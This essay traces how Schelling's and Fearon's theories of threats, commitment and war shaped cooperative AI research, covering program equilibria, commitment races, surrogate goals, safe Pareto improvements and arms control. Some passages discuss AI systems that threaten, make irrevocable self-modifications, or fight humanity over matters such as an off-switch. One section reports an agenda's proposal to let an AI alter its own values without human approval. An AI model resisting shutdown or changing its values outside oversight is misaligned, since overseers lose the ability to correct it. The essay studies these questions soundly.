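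The third RAND-era text on threats is Nash's 1953 article. Clifton cites it among works on games in which players can commit themselves. Nash first wrote it as a RAND paper, but Clifton's reference gives only the journal.

Clifton's vocabulary owes more to Schelling than his references suggest. He writes several times of "compellent threats", a term that goes back to Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, which Clifton never cites. The term is better evidence of Schelling's influence than a general resemblance would be, because extortion can be described without it. But political scientists had used the term for half a century by then, and Clifton could have picked it up from them.

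He cites later writers on several points that Schelling and Ellsberg had discussed. He cites a 1985 article by the economist Joel Sobel for the way a threatener builds credibility by repeatedly keeping his word, and a 1987 chapter by Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, for visible anger as a sign that somebody will carry out a threat. For the credibility of threats, he cites a 1991 article on deterrence by Marc Kilgour and Frank Zagare and a 1997 article on extortion. These choices make sense for somebody who wants to build formal models, because much of the later work contains equations that a researcher can adapt, while Schelling argued mostly through examples.

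Clifton's lack of a source on nuclear deterrence itself is harder to explain. He proposes deterrence as a case study of threats, along with ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, and he cites at least one source for each of the other three, including a podcast about kidnapping. He also calls nuclear weapons an obvious example of a technology that changed bargaining between powerful actors, again without a source. He wanted the case studies to examine what people lose and gain by making threats, how much third parties suffer, and what makes a target vulnerable. Wohlstetter and Schelling had both written at length about vulnerability, and Kahn had written about the damage a nuclear war would do.

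Nothing in the agenda suggests that Clifton used the strategists' work on which weapons make a surprise attack more tempting. He was only proposing the study, so he may have meant to look for the literature later. He may also have thought that nuclear deterrence was too familiar to need a reference.

He did use some other Cold War work. He thought that, at first sight, conflict seemed less likely if one actor dominated the development of AI than if several shared power. But he warned that research on states suggested a more complicated answer, and cited two articles from 1964. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that a world with several great powers is more stable, while Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two is. Both articles concern the number of powerful states more than the threats and weapons that occupied the strategists at RAND.

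### Fearon and Schelling in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*

Dafoe and colleagues use Fearon and Powell to help organise their argument. They divide what agents need for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They begin the part on commitment by explaining that the first two address failures caused by wrong or insufficient information, but that cooperation can fail for other reasons. They then cite Fearon and Powell for the view that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of information or commitment problems.

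The first three of their headings therefore match the two causes of war. This match is better evidence of influence than the citation alone, because authors who listed the skills needed for cooperation without this theory in mind might well have produced a different list. The match is also unsurprising, since the paper's first author had studied the causes of war.

They treat indivisible stakes more carefully than Clifton does. In a footnote, they mention indivisibility as a possible third cause of conflict, and add that it may itself depend on the parties' inability to commit to a gamble. In another footnote, they warn that information and commitment problems often occur together in practice, and that solving one can sometimes substitute for solving the other.

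They also apply the theory to much more than war between states. A buyer may fear that the seller will deliver faulty goods, and the seller may fear that the buyer won't pay, so neither trades unless something like a credit card company or a consumer protection law makes their promises credible. In domestic politics, rulers who can't make credible promises, or can't trust the promises of their challengers, may be left with repression or civil war. Here they cite two more works by Fearon, one on ethnic conflict and one on why some civil wars last so long. They cite a 1999 work by Powell for the claim that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power.

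Dafoe and colleagues list five works by Fearon, while Clifton lists only one. Besides his works on war and civil conflict, they include his 1997 article on how governments signal their intentions. It distinguishes between tying one's hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands when he makes a public threat that will lose him support if he later backs down. He sinks costs when he pays up front for something, such as moving troops, and can't recover the money whatever happens afterwards. The article develops the idea of audience costs from Fearon's 1994 article, which Dafoe and colleagues don't list.

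The fifth entry is Fearon's talk "Two kinds of cooperative AI challenges: Game play and game design". He gave it in December 2020 at a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Dafoe and colleagues prepared their paper for the same workshop. The talk's title resembles the paper's distinction between helping one agent do well in a given situation and changing the rules so that a whole population does better.

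Fearon's talk is clear evidence of personal contact, since it put one of the main rationalist theorists of war in front of machine learning researchers. But the paper's authors were already using his theory by then, so their framework can't have come from the talk. They had written a first draft in August 2019, and in June 2020 the organisers were already circulating a statement that listed understanding, communication, commitments and institutions.

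Dafoe and colleagues cite Schelling for a different purpose, where they arrange games on a scale from pure common interest to pure conflict, with "mixed motives" in between. Their citation label, "Sch80", fits the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling used "mixed-motive" for games whose players share some interests and disagree about others. The distinction supports the paper's main complaint about machine learning, that researchers have spent too much effort on games of pure conflict like chess and Go. Schelling therefore matters more to their argument than to Clifton's, even though they cite him only in one list of sources.

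They don't cite Schelling on commitment. They mention burning one's boats, which works the same way as the burned bridges in his book, but cite someone else's 1959 work for it. They also cite a 1971 work, labelled "Sch71", as an early model of interacting agents. This is almost certainly Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated when people have only mild preferences about their neighbours. A search for his name would count it as a second citation, although it has nothing to do with threats or war.

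Their references omit Ellsberg, Kahn, Kaplan, Fey and Ramsay, and both of the works by Jervis that Clifton used. They do list another book by Jervis, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, under 1989, although it was first published in 1970. The book is about how governments try to control other governments' impressions of them, which suits a paper on honest and deceptive communication.

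The paper cites several surveys for the general claim that commitment problems undermine cooperation, including one from 2007 on the economics of conflict and another from 2011 on the reasons for wars. Such surveys introduce machine learning researchers to the subject quickly, but also make them less likely to go back to the books it grew out of. When the paper mentions disarmament as a possible application of commitment, it cites a 2017 computer science paper that treats disarmament as a game, rather than Schelling and Halperin.

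They also do not cite Clifton, although his agenda had been out for eleven months. They do cite ARCHES, which they describe as a recent agenda from the AI safety community that partly concerns cooperation. Their first draft predates the publication of Clifton's agenda, so the two groups probably found Fearon's and Powell's articles independently. By 2020 these articles were a standard starting point for work on why rational parties fight.

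### Two views of the Cold War record

Most of Clifton's agenda is theory, and he wanted to know whether such theory affects what governments and companies do. He proposed studying how earlier formal research had influenced important decisions, or failed to. His examples are the influence of cryptography on computer security, the use of mathematical proofs to check software, and the use of game theory in geopolitics, for which he refers readers to Weintraub. He thus saw the Cold War game theorists as having once been in a position like his own.

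Clifton's warning about Cold War strategy, for which he cites Kaplan, appears in a passage on how his own research might do harm. He also mentions the danger of understanding commitment too well. A theory of how to make commitments credible can help parties keep a peace agreement, but it can also help an extortionist make an effective threat. Clifton therefore considers the dangers of the research an important subject to study.

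Clifton's warning would be more useful if he had said what the strategists got wrong. They might have assumed too much rationality, or reasoned well from false beliefs about the Soviet Union, or given sensible advice that officials misused. Each would call for a different precaution in work on AI. Clifton gives no example and cites no page of Kaplan's book, so readers don't know what to avoid.

Dafoe and colleagues also worry that their research could help people coerce others. They define coercion as getting something from somebody through threats or force, and say it requires many of the same skills as cooperation. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. They ask whether some skills favour cooperation, and suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than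 those an agent can make alone. They cite nobody in the main text of their passage on coercive skills, and the two strategists they name in a footnote are Machiavelli and Sun Tzu.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" draws a much more hopeful lesson from the nuclear age than Clifton does. It suggests that gains in coercive skill will mostly cancel out if everyone makes them, just as two chess players who both train may remain evenly matched. It says this applies best to coercion that only transfers wealth, but that deterrence will often cancel out destructive abilities too. As evidence, it says that nuclear weapons haven't led to more destruction, because leaders who have them have become far less aggressive towards each other.

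They give no source for this claim. Wohlstetter would have disputed part of it, because he thought deterrence depended on which weapons would survive an attack.

The absence of a nuclear war is also weaker evidence that deterrence is safe than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the chance of reaching 2020 without one would still have been about 49 per cent. A peaceful record of that length is therefore quite likely even if deterrence carried a serious risk throughout. Schelling made the same point when he compared it to surviving a round of Russian roulette.

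## How the concepts were changed to fit AI agents

Schelling, Fearon and Powell wrote about people and governments, who can describe their intentions but can't let anyone read them. A program's intentions, if that is the right word, are in its code, and anyone with a copy can run it to see what it would do. AI researchers changed the older concepts mainly to make use of this access to code. The new versions often fail because one agent can't be sure that the program it has read is the one it is dealing with.

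### Commitments written in code

Schelling's house buyer needed a third person to bet that he wouldn't pay above a set price, and an army that burned its bridges to rule out retreat needed the enemy to see that it had. Such commitments remove an option or make it expensive, and they usually bind a party regardless of what the other side is like. A program can commit more selectively, because it can read the other side's program first and choose its move based on what it finds.

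Clifton's agenda describes a simple case that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out in 2004. Two players face a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing a move. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two programs' source code is identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both cooperate, and each player gets −1. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the opponent's program defects. The player who switched then gets −2 if the new program defects and −3 if it cooperates, so switching always lowers that player's payoff. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, an equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. In the ordinary one-round game, mutual cooperation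 is never an equilibrium. These programs can make each player's move depend on the other's at the same moment, which Schelling's two donors to the Red Cross could not do with their gifts, so the donors had to give in small instalments.

Tennenholtz's program is too strict for practical use, since it defects against a copy of itself with one extra blank space. Caspar Oesterheld published a more tolerant version in 2019, which *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarises and extends. With a small probability it cooperates outright, and otherwise it does whatever the other program does when playing against it. It finds this out by running the other program, which may run it in turn, and so on until a run cooperates outright. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, a chain between two copies lasts about twenty steps on average. A program that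 always defects would benefit from Oesterheld's program cooperating outright one time in twenty, but would still average −1.9, which is worse than the −1 it could have had by cooperating.

Conditional commitments help less when the agents disagree about what to cooperate on. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 forum post, therefore distinguishes the Prisoner's Dilemma from bargaining problems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents have an obvious outcome to aim for, and each can commit to doing its part if the others do theirs. In Chicken, or a dispute over how to divide something, several outcomes are efficient and each agent prefers a different one. Programs that read each other's code can support any of these outcomes, but reading the code does not determine which one they reach.

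Reading an agent's code is also not always enough to know how it will act. Clifton imagines two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each may have read the other's program and still not know whether the program's output determines which button the other presses. He suggests looking at zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He also points out that AI systems lack the visible signs of anger that people use to show they mean what they say, so in some ways credibility may be harder for AI systems to establish than for people.

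### The commitment race

In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, provided that the other driver sees it. *The Commitment Races problem* replaces order in time with the order in which agents learn about each other. Kokotajlo's agents are "consequentialists", by which he means that they choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Unless they worry enough about their reputation, they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to any threat they believe. An agent that commits before it learns of another's commitments can therefore influence the other's behaviour, while an agent that learns first has to adapt. So each has a reason to commit early, when it still knows little.

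The danger is that two early commitments turn out to be incompatible. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one defines fair shares by Nash's bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative from 1975. Suppose two such systems must divide ten units of a resource, of which the first can use all ten and the second at most five. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 6.67 and the second 3.33. If the first has committed to fight for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second for its Nash share, their demands add up to 11.67 units, more than the ten available.

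One objection is that agents this clever would see the collision coming. Kokotajlo replies that they would all gain if everyone waited and thought longer, but each gains by committing before the others, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. A second objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that software can edit its own code to give itself a lifelong resolve that people can't summon at will. He adds that a powerful system may have less to fear from retaliation and less reason to protect its reputation. Schelling took some comfort in how hard it is to make firm commitments outside his "cross my heart" society, but software may remove that obstacle. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is a big one, but he says the stakes justify more work on it.

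The main reply on LessWrong is that a rational agent needn't give in to another agent's commitment just because it has learned of it. For example, two agents have $10 to split. One considers an even split fair, and the other has committed to taking $6 or leaving both with nothing. The first agent accepts this demand with a probability slightly below five in six, say 82 per cent. The demander then gets $4.92 on average, less than the $5 it would have got by asking for half. For a demand of $8, the probability of acceptance would have to be slightly below five in eight. An agent that foresees this policy gains nothing by committing to an excessive demand, however early, so it has no reason to race to commit first.

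An agent that sometimes refuses gets $3.28 on average against an opponent that did not foresee the policy, when it could have had $4 by giving in every time. It accepts this loss because the policy discourages others from making such demands. But a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would abandon the policy and take the $4 when facing an opponent who is already bound to its demand. So the policy is itself a commitment, which has to be in place and known before the demand arrives. The policy also doesn't settle what is fair. Two honest agents with different standards of fairness would still sometimes refuse each other, though a small disagreement would rarely prevent a deal.

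*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that agents need not hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes provided it fixes its commitment before looking at the other's. The post proposes a proportionate punishment for demands that overlap. If both sides claim 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. By the same rule, two claims of 60 per cent would leave each side with 20. Within days the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by making an exception for opponents who bound themselves without knowing about the exception, in which case blind stubbornness would again be rewarded.

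Clifton proposed more modest commitments. Instead of demanding the whole prize, an agent could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular split. With the payoffs in the Chicken table, choosing at random is worth −0.1 to each player, so both would prefer any split. But many splits are possible, and the method fails if the two agents name different ones. An agent might also promise to withdraw its demand if it clashed with another. However, an opponent who knew this could demand as much as it liked, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes in an April 2026 agenda.

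More openness may not help. Clifton observes that a country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device under construction, but also that openness can give a rival more reason to commit itself, since a driver in a game of chicken gains little by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

In Fearon's account, states have secrets that they can't credibly reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume instead that an agent can prove its claims, for example by submitting to an inspection. This might seem to solve the problem by itself, because economists showed in the 1980s that when everyone can prove their strength, the strongest often have a reason to do so, then the next strongest, and so on, until anyone who stays silent is assumed to be weak.

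Their example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, shows why a strong country might keep quiet anyway. One country proposes how to divide some territory with a second, whose army may be weak or strong. War is worth 0.5 of the territory to the second country if its army is strong, but only 0.1 if it is weak. War against a strong army is worth 0.3 to the first country. As with the tough or weak opponent in the earlier example, the first country will risk offering only 0.1 if it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough. If the army is strong, the second country rejects the offer and they fight.

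The second country could let inspectors in, but they would learn the location of a weak point as well as the strength of the army. Without an inspection, the first country has to guess between two locations, and it doesn't attack because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. If that strike reduced the second country's payoff by 0.2, the second country, if strong, would end up with 0.3 after allowing an inspection, less than the 0.5 it expects from war, so it refuses.

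A conditional device lets the second country open its gates only to an opponent whose own device will not exploit the weak point and will offer, say, 0.6 if the army proves strong. The first country then keeps 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would have got from war, and both are better off. Making each device depend on the other risks a circular definition. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this circularity first with devices that recognise one another, much like Tennenholtz's program, and then with programs that test each other's behaviour, as Oesterheld's does.

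The main result is a "folk theorem", a theorem about which outcomes an equilibrium can support. Whatever private information an agent has, the agent can expect some minimum payoff, even if the others pool what they know and try to make that payoff as low as possible. Any feasible outcome that gives every agent at least its minimum can be an equilibrium, including the efficient ones, where no agent could do better without another doing worse. So in the model, wars caused by private information can be avoided.

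Fey and Ramsay showed that no procedure can guarantee peace when strength is secret and war does little damage. Their result depended on weak states being able to pass for strong ones, which they can't do if they must prove their strength. The division then only has to suit the two armies' actual strengths, and once both sides know these, there is always a division that both prefer to war.

A program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, so the design prevents each program from detecting how deep in the chain of simulations it is running. The programs must also occasionally cooperate unconditionally, or they might never finish running. A program that cheats can exploit this, but it gains only a little.

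The scheme assumes that each agent has the other's true code, so an agent would need a way to tell a true copy from a fake. The copy may differ from the system that will act, or it may be genuine today while its owner plans to replace the original tomorrow. Other versions may be running elsewhere. More capable agents might get better at checking copies, but also at forging them. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise part of this problem. They say that it is hard to show that shared code really governs an agent's behaviour, and that neither AI systems nor human institutions are yet transparent enough for their scheme. They present the scheme as an ideal standard that could guide research.

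Sharing code can also reveal secrets that the agent meant to disclose only under certain conditions. One suggestion is to keep the strategy code separate from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box, which would report only their decisions and erase its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. The box would prevent leaks, but each agent would still have to trust that the other had put a true copy of itself inside.

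### Giving a threat a harmless target

In Schelling's account, the target of a threat can make itself unreachable or appear too obstinate to care, but what it values stays the same. Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 that an AI could also change what it values by adopting a surrogate goal, so that others threaten that goal instead of what the AI or its principal already values. For instance, the AI might come to care about the survival of a file that is of no use to anyone.

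In Clifton's example, the target hands its decisions to a representative that has such a goal. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the target's true interests, and the second is the threatener's payoff.

| | Threat against the true goal | Threat against the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Representative gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| Representative refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |

The representative treats losing the surrogate as a loss of 10, so it is equally likely to give in to either threat. In Ellsberg's terms, its critical risk is one half for both. The threatener gains the same from either threat if the representative gives in, but if the representative refuses, the threatener loses 1.9 with the surrogate threat and 2 with the other. It therefore prefers to threaten the surrogate, and carrying out that threat does not harm the target's true interests.

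Suppose the representative refuses three times in ten. If threats are aimed at the true goal, the target loses 6.5 on average and the threatener gains 2.9. With the surrogate goal in place, the target loses 3.5 and the threatener gains 2.93. The target still gives in as often as before, because the surrogate goal makes failed extortion harmless but doesn't protect against extortion that succeeds. It also makes threats slightly more attractive, lowering the chance of success the threatener needs from 28.6 per cent to 27.5 per cent.

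A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the representative really cares about it. A representative that was only pretending would never give in to threats against the surrogate, so a threatener who suspected this would threaten the true goal instead. Clifton thinks advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so they may have to demonstrate their goals through their actions. But an agent that makes sacrifices for a useless file to show that it cares is neglecting what it really values. Clifton suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might reveal the goal without revealing how the agent will respond to a threat.

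He also worries that an agent that protects its true goal with a surrogate could, by the same reasoning, protect the surrogate with a second one, which would have to cost the threatener even less to threaten. If each layer took another 0.1 off the threatener's cost, ten layers would halve it, and the agent could expect more threats and would lose more by giving in to them.

### Safe Pareto improvements

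A surrogate goal can help both sides without their having to agree on who should get what. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised this property in a 2022 paper under the name "safe Pareto improvement". Let *p* stand for the bargaining strategies of all the agents, and let *f* be a change that turns them into new strategies *f*(*p*). The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every *p* in some given set and every agent *i*,

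*u*<sub>i</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*p*)

where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's payoff. It is "safe" because nobody has to know which strategies the agents would otherwise have used. The solutions of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, by contrast, only prevent a conflict if both sides accept the same one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls its second example renegotiation. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One will demand half, and the other will demand 80 per cent and set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each could keep its demand but add a clause that proposes what to do if talks fail and applies only if the other agent has one too. If both propose fighting for control without doomsday devices, they do that instead. This removes the worst outcome without either agent giving up bargaining power. A simulated war, which Clifton had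 taken from Powell's argument about indivisible prizes, can serve the same purpose if both sides agree to honour its result whenever bargaining fails.

An agent may still refuse to take part because the other side may demand more if a breakdown in talks becomes less harmful. The two sides may also each insist on a different improvement, which recreates the bargaining problem that the method was supposed to avoid. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, every agent individually prefers to take part. Roughly, an agent should accept only fallback outcomes that are no better for the other side than its own complete surrender would have been, so that the other side can't profit from provoking a breakdown.

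But the proof assumes that the agents commit independently of each other, and that each can check what the other's program would have done in situations that never arise. It also assumes that agents don't expect a harder bargain from those who decline to take part.

Researchers also haven't settled what a participant must promise about its demands. It might promise that its demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part. But an agent could keep that promise by always demanding 60 per cent, even if it would have demanded only 50 had it known from the start that the other side would refuse to take part. Some researchers therefore want a stricter condition, that the agent demand only what it would have demanded with that knowledge. If they are right, timing matters more, because an agent that sets its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal may already be counting on the goal's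 protection, and may ask for too much.

Oesterheld has pointed out a more basic gap, which is that a change may improve on every strategy in the given set and still be worse for an agent than some strategy outside the set. So showing that an agent should prefer the improved version to the original doesn't show that the agent should use either.

According to the 2026 agenda, advanced AI systems would probably use these methods without help. The main risk it identifies is that someone will rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes an exception for cases where it is impossible to consult people, and tests of whether current language models recommend commitments that would rule out such options.

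The exception lets an AI change its own values when nobody can object, so bargaining theory alone can't settle whether developers should allow it. According to the agenda, the added risk is likely to be minimal, but an AI with bad values might also be the one that decides whether anyone is available to object.

### From Fearon's causes to the 2022 taxonomy

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask Fearon's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities or better. They define costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for every agent involved than some available alternative. They keep Fearon's two main causes, private information and commitment problems, and add miscoordination and preferences for conflict.

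*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to the same series of posts, explains why the list is longer. If agents can disclose secrets and bind themselves well enough, they can avoid conflicts that arise from Fearon's two causes. They may not reach that level of disclosure and commitment, because adopting the necessary technology could be risky while several systems are still competing for power, and because checking another agent's code may take too much computation. Even if they do, disclosure and commitment alone won't remove the two added causes.

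Fearon's model left little room for miscoordination, because one state makes a final demand and the other accepts it or fights. When both sides commit at the same time, each can pursue the outcome it prefers, as when two agents follow different notions of fairness. If those outcomes are incompatible, the agents will clash even if each knows everything about the other's strength and can keep its promises. The new category therefore brings back a danger that Schelling described with his crossing letters and that the later theory of war largely left aside.

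A preference for conflict undermines a different assumption, that war is costly to both sides. Fearon's bargaining range is only as wide as their combined costs of war. If those costs were 0.1 each, but one side enjoyed the other's losses enough to turn its own cost into a gain of 0.15, they would sum to −0.05 and the range would disappear. No settlement would then suit both sides better than war, so the conflict wouldn't count as costly under the definition above, though it might be terrible for the people caught up in it. States can be spiteful too, but researchers can assume that most governments want to avoid being attacked, and they can't yet assume anything similar about an AI whose preferences emerge from training.

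### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

CLR's work is mostly about conflict between AI systems. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and humanity. It draws directly on both of Schelling's books, including *Arms and Influence*, which neither 2020 agenda cites in its discussion of threats. Goldstein considers AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, that reason strategically, and that are about as powerful as humanity. The last condition matters because the model doesn't apply if one side is so much stronger that it has no reason to bargain.

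His first cause of war is disagreement about who would win. In his version of the model, war destroys a fraction of what is at stake. If war would destroy 20 per cent and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, fighting seems to be worth 56 per cent of the total to each, so no peaceful split can satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. Nobody knows how to turn a multiple-choice test score into a chance of winning a war, there are no past wars between humans and AI to go by, and the weapons might be largely digital. This uncertainty might not cause disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure and reach the same estimate, so he adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and that people may be overconfident because they can only imagine AI as a docile servant.

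DiGiovanni and Clifton hope that software can be unusually easy to read, and they describe what agents could achieve with tools that don't yet exist. Goldstein describes what happens without those tools, starting from the fact that present systems are hard to interpret. Which account applies depends largely on whether the tools are developed before the systems that would need them.

His second cause is a shift in power. As AI systems improve, a bargain made now may later look too generous to humanity, and humanity knows this. He cites Fearon's later work to show that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through gradual shifts, but argues that AI may produce sudden ones, through abilities that emerge unexpectedly or systems that improve themselves. Some of the obvious subjects for a bargain would themselves shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and gaining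 a right to self-improvement would strengthen it. Finland faced the same problem in 1939 over the islands Stalin wanted.

The third cause concerns how a war might spread. Goldstein gives the following payoffs for a choice between limited and total war.

| | Total war | Limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. Schelling argued that conspicuous limits, such as a river, a coastline, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, help armies do this. Goldstein points out that many of these limits work because both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that we could spare in return for it sparing ours. Its data centres may be inside human cities, and biological weapons wouldn't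 hurt it.

He classifies this as a commitment problem, but the situation in his table is miscoordination under the 2022 taxonomy. Once both sides expect a limited war, neither gains by breaking the limit, since keeping it yields 0.4 and breaking it yields 0.3, so neither has to bind itself. They lack a limit that both would recognise, so agreeing on limits in advance would do more good than a way of enforcing them.

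CLR's researchers changed the theory to fit software. Several of Goldstein's remedies would instead make AI systems more like states, so that the theory would fit them better. He suggests giving them a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could have a border. He revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list" for military acts, which might match each human city to a cluster of computers. He also wants better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and trade or political rights that would give them more to lose.

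He also suggests building AI systems to many different designs, so that they struggle to act together against people. DiGiovanni and Clifton draw nearly the opposite lesson for conflict among AI systems, because separately built systems may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Measures that help AI systems trust one another could also help them act together against people.

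## Arms control and stable deterrence

Goldstein's proposed limits on how fast AI systems improve are a kind of arms control. Schelling and Morton Halperin, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote one of the founding books on that subject, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Clifton doesn't cite. Ideas about arms control reached AI research mainly through people who study states.

### Cooperation between armed enemies

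Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as part of military policy, whereas most people who wanted disarmament in the 1950s saw military planning as its opposite. Schelling and Halperin started from the idea that enemies share interests even in how they arm, because a war can leave both worse off. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), calls this the fundamental postulate of arms control. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate about something, but they didn't expect the two to have strong reasons to cooperate over weapons, where the conflict seemed sharpest.

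Schelling's 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* lists three aims of arms control: to make war less likely, to limit it if it comes, and to reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it. The article adds that arms control need not lower the level of armament.

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, explains why fewer weapons need not mean more safety. What the weapons can hit matters more than how many there are. A missile too inaccurate to destroy the enemy's missiles can still destroy a city, so it is useful for retaliating but not for a disarming first strike. Schelling compares two opposing forces of such missiles to an exchange of hostages. He also warns that arms control of this kind could cost more than it saves, since weapons that can survive an attack may be expensive.

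Cheating can be more tempting when both sides have few missiles. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has fewer than twice as many missiles as it does. If both have 1,000, a side that cheats has to build and hide another 1,000 to become dangerous, but if both have ten, it needs only ten more. Schelling thought that arms races might be more violent if they started from a low level.

He used the same two-to-one rule to argue for exchanging information. Suppose neither side can count the other's missiles, and each has to allow for three times the real number. To keep the ratio it fears below two to one, each side then needs more than one and a half times as many missiles as the other really has. They can't both have that, so neither can stop building. If they could count, they could both stop at the same modest number. But evidence of how many missiles a country has may also reveal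 their locations to an attacker.

Arms control did not depend on trust. Schelling thought enemies might find it easier to reach an understanding if they admitted they distrusted each other. He recalled that ancient despots exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and even exchanged spies so that each could get reliable news of the other.

Arms control didn't always depend on a treaty. When Schelling wrote, the nuclear powers had stopped testing weapons without signing a formal agreement, and each side would probably have resumed if the other had. He thought informal limits had to be simple, like the focal points in his earlier work. Both sides can recognise a ban on all tests, but they are unlikely to settle separately on the same list of permitted sizes and altitudes.

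He was less hopeful about detailed agreements. A reconnaissance satellite may reassure a government that nobody is about to attack it, or it may show an attacker where to aim. Experts must work out which effect matters more, and new technology may change the answer before diplomats finish negotiating.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability usually means both crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, and arms-race stability, in which neither side has a reason to build up its forces. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, narrows both definitions to incentives that come from fear of the other side's first strike. Building missiles for prestige is therefore not a sign of instability under his definition.

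Acton argues that the two conditions differ mainly in time scale. A government that fears for its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes, disperse them within hours, move existing missiles within months or build new ones over several years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. According to Acton, this was partly why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, a step that was meant to make Soviet forces safer but led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

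Cold War analysts' mathematical models of first strikes mostly covered things that are easy to measure, such as the strength of missile silos and the accuracy of missiles. Acton points out that panic, bad advice and poor communication also affect whether a government strikes first.

Jervis also pointed out that the standard analysis compares striking first with being struck first and neglects how much a government values continued peace. In the earlier example based on Ellsberg's critical risk, a government lost 95 by striking first, 100 by being struck first and nothing if peace lasted, so it should have waited unless it thought an attack was more than 95 per cent likely. If the same government expects to lose 90 even if peace lasts, it does better to strike when it thinks an attack is more than 50 per cent likely, even though neither side's weapons have changed.

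Jervis concluded that arms controllers had paid too little attention to preventive war and to the political conflicts that make peace look intolerable. He found it hard to name even one war that both sides would have wanted to undo as soon as it started.

Stability can also make local wars more likely, because if two governments are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, one of them may feel freer to start a small conventional one. Schelling and Halperin saw this problem and thought that more local wars might be acceptable if total war became less likely.

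Schelling's work on arms control was in some conflict with his theory of threats. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a memo on Berlin that he wrote to advise President Kennedy, who read it in July 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should use them to raise the risk the Soviet leaders saw, and should choose targets for the message they conveyed. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and so on until one side decided to take the advantage of a full first strike. This conflict between stability and coercion helps explain how later researchers could take up one part of Schelling's work and leave the rest.

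### Arms control and the mathematics of secrets

The United States set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and the agency's funding helped produce some of the mathematics that war theorists later used. Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied the dynamics of arms control negotiations under contract to the agency. They wanted to understand gradual disarmament when neither side knows what an agreement would be worth to it. Their work became a foundation of the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, in which the same players play a game many times and not all of them know the payoffs.

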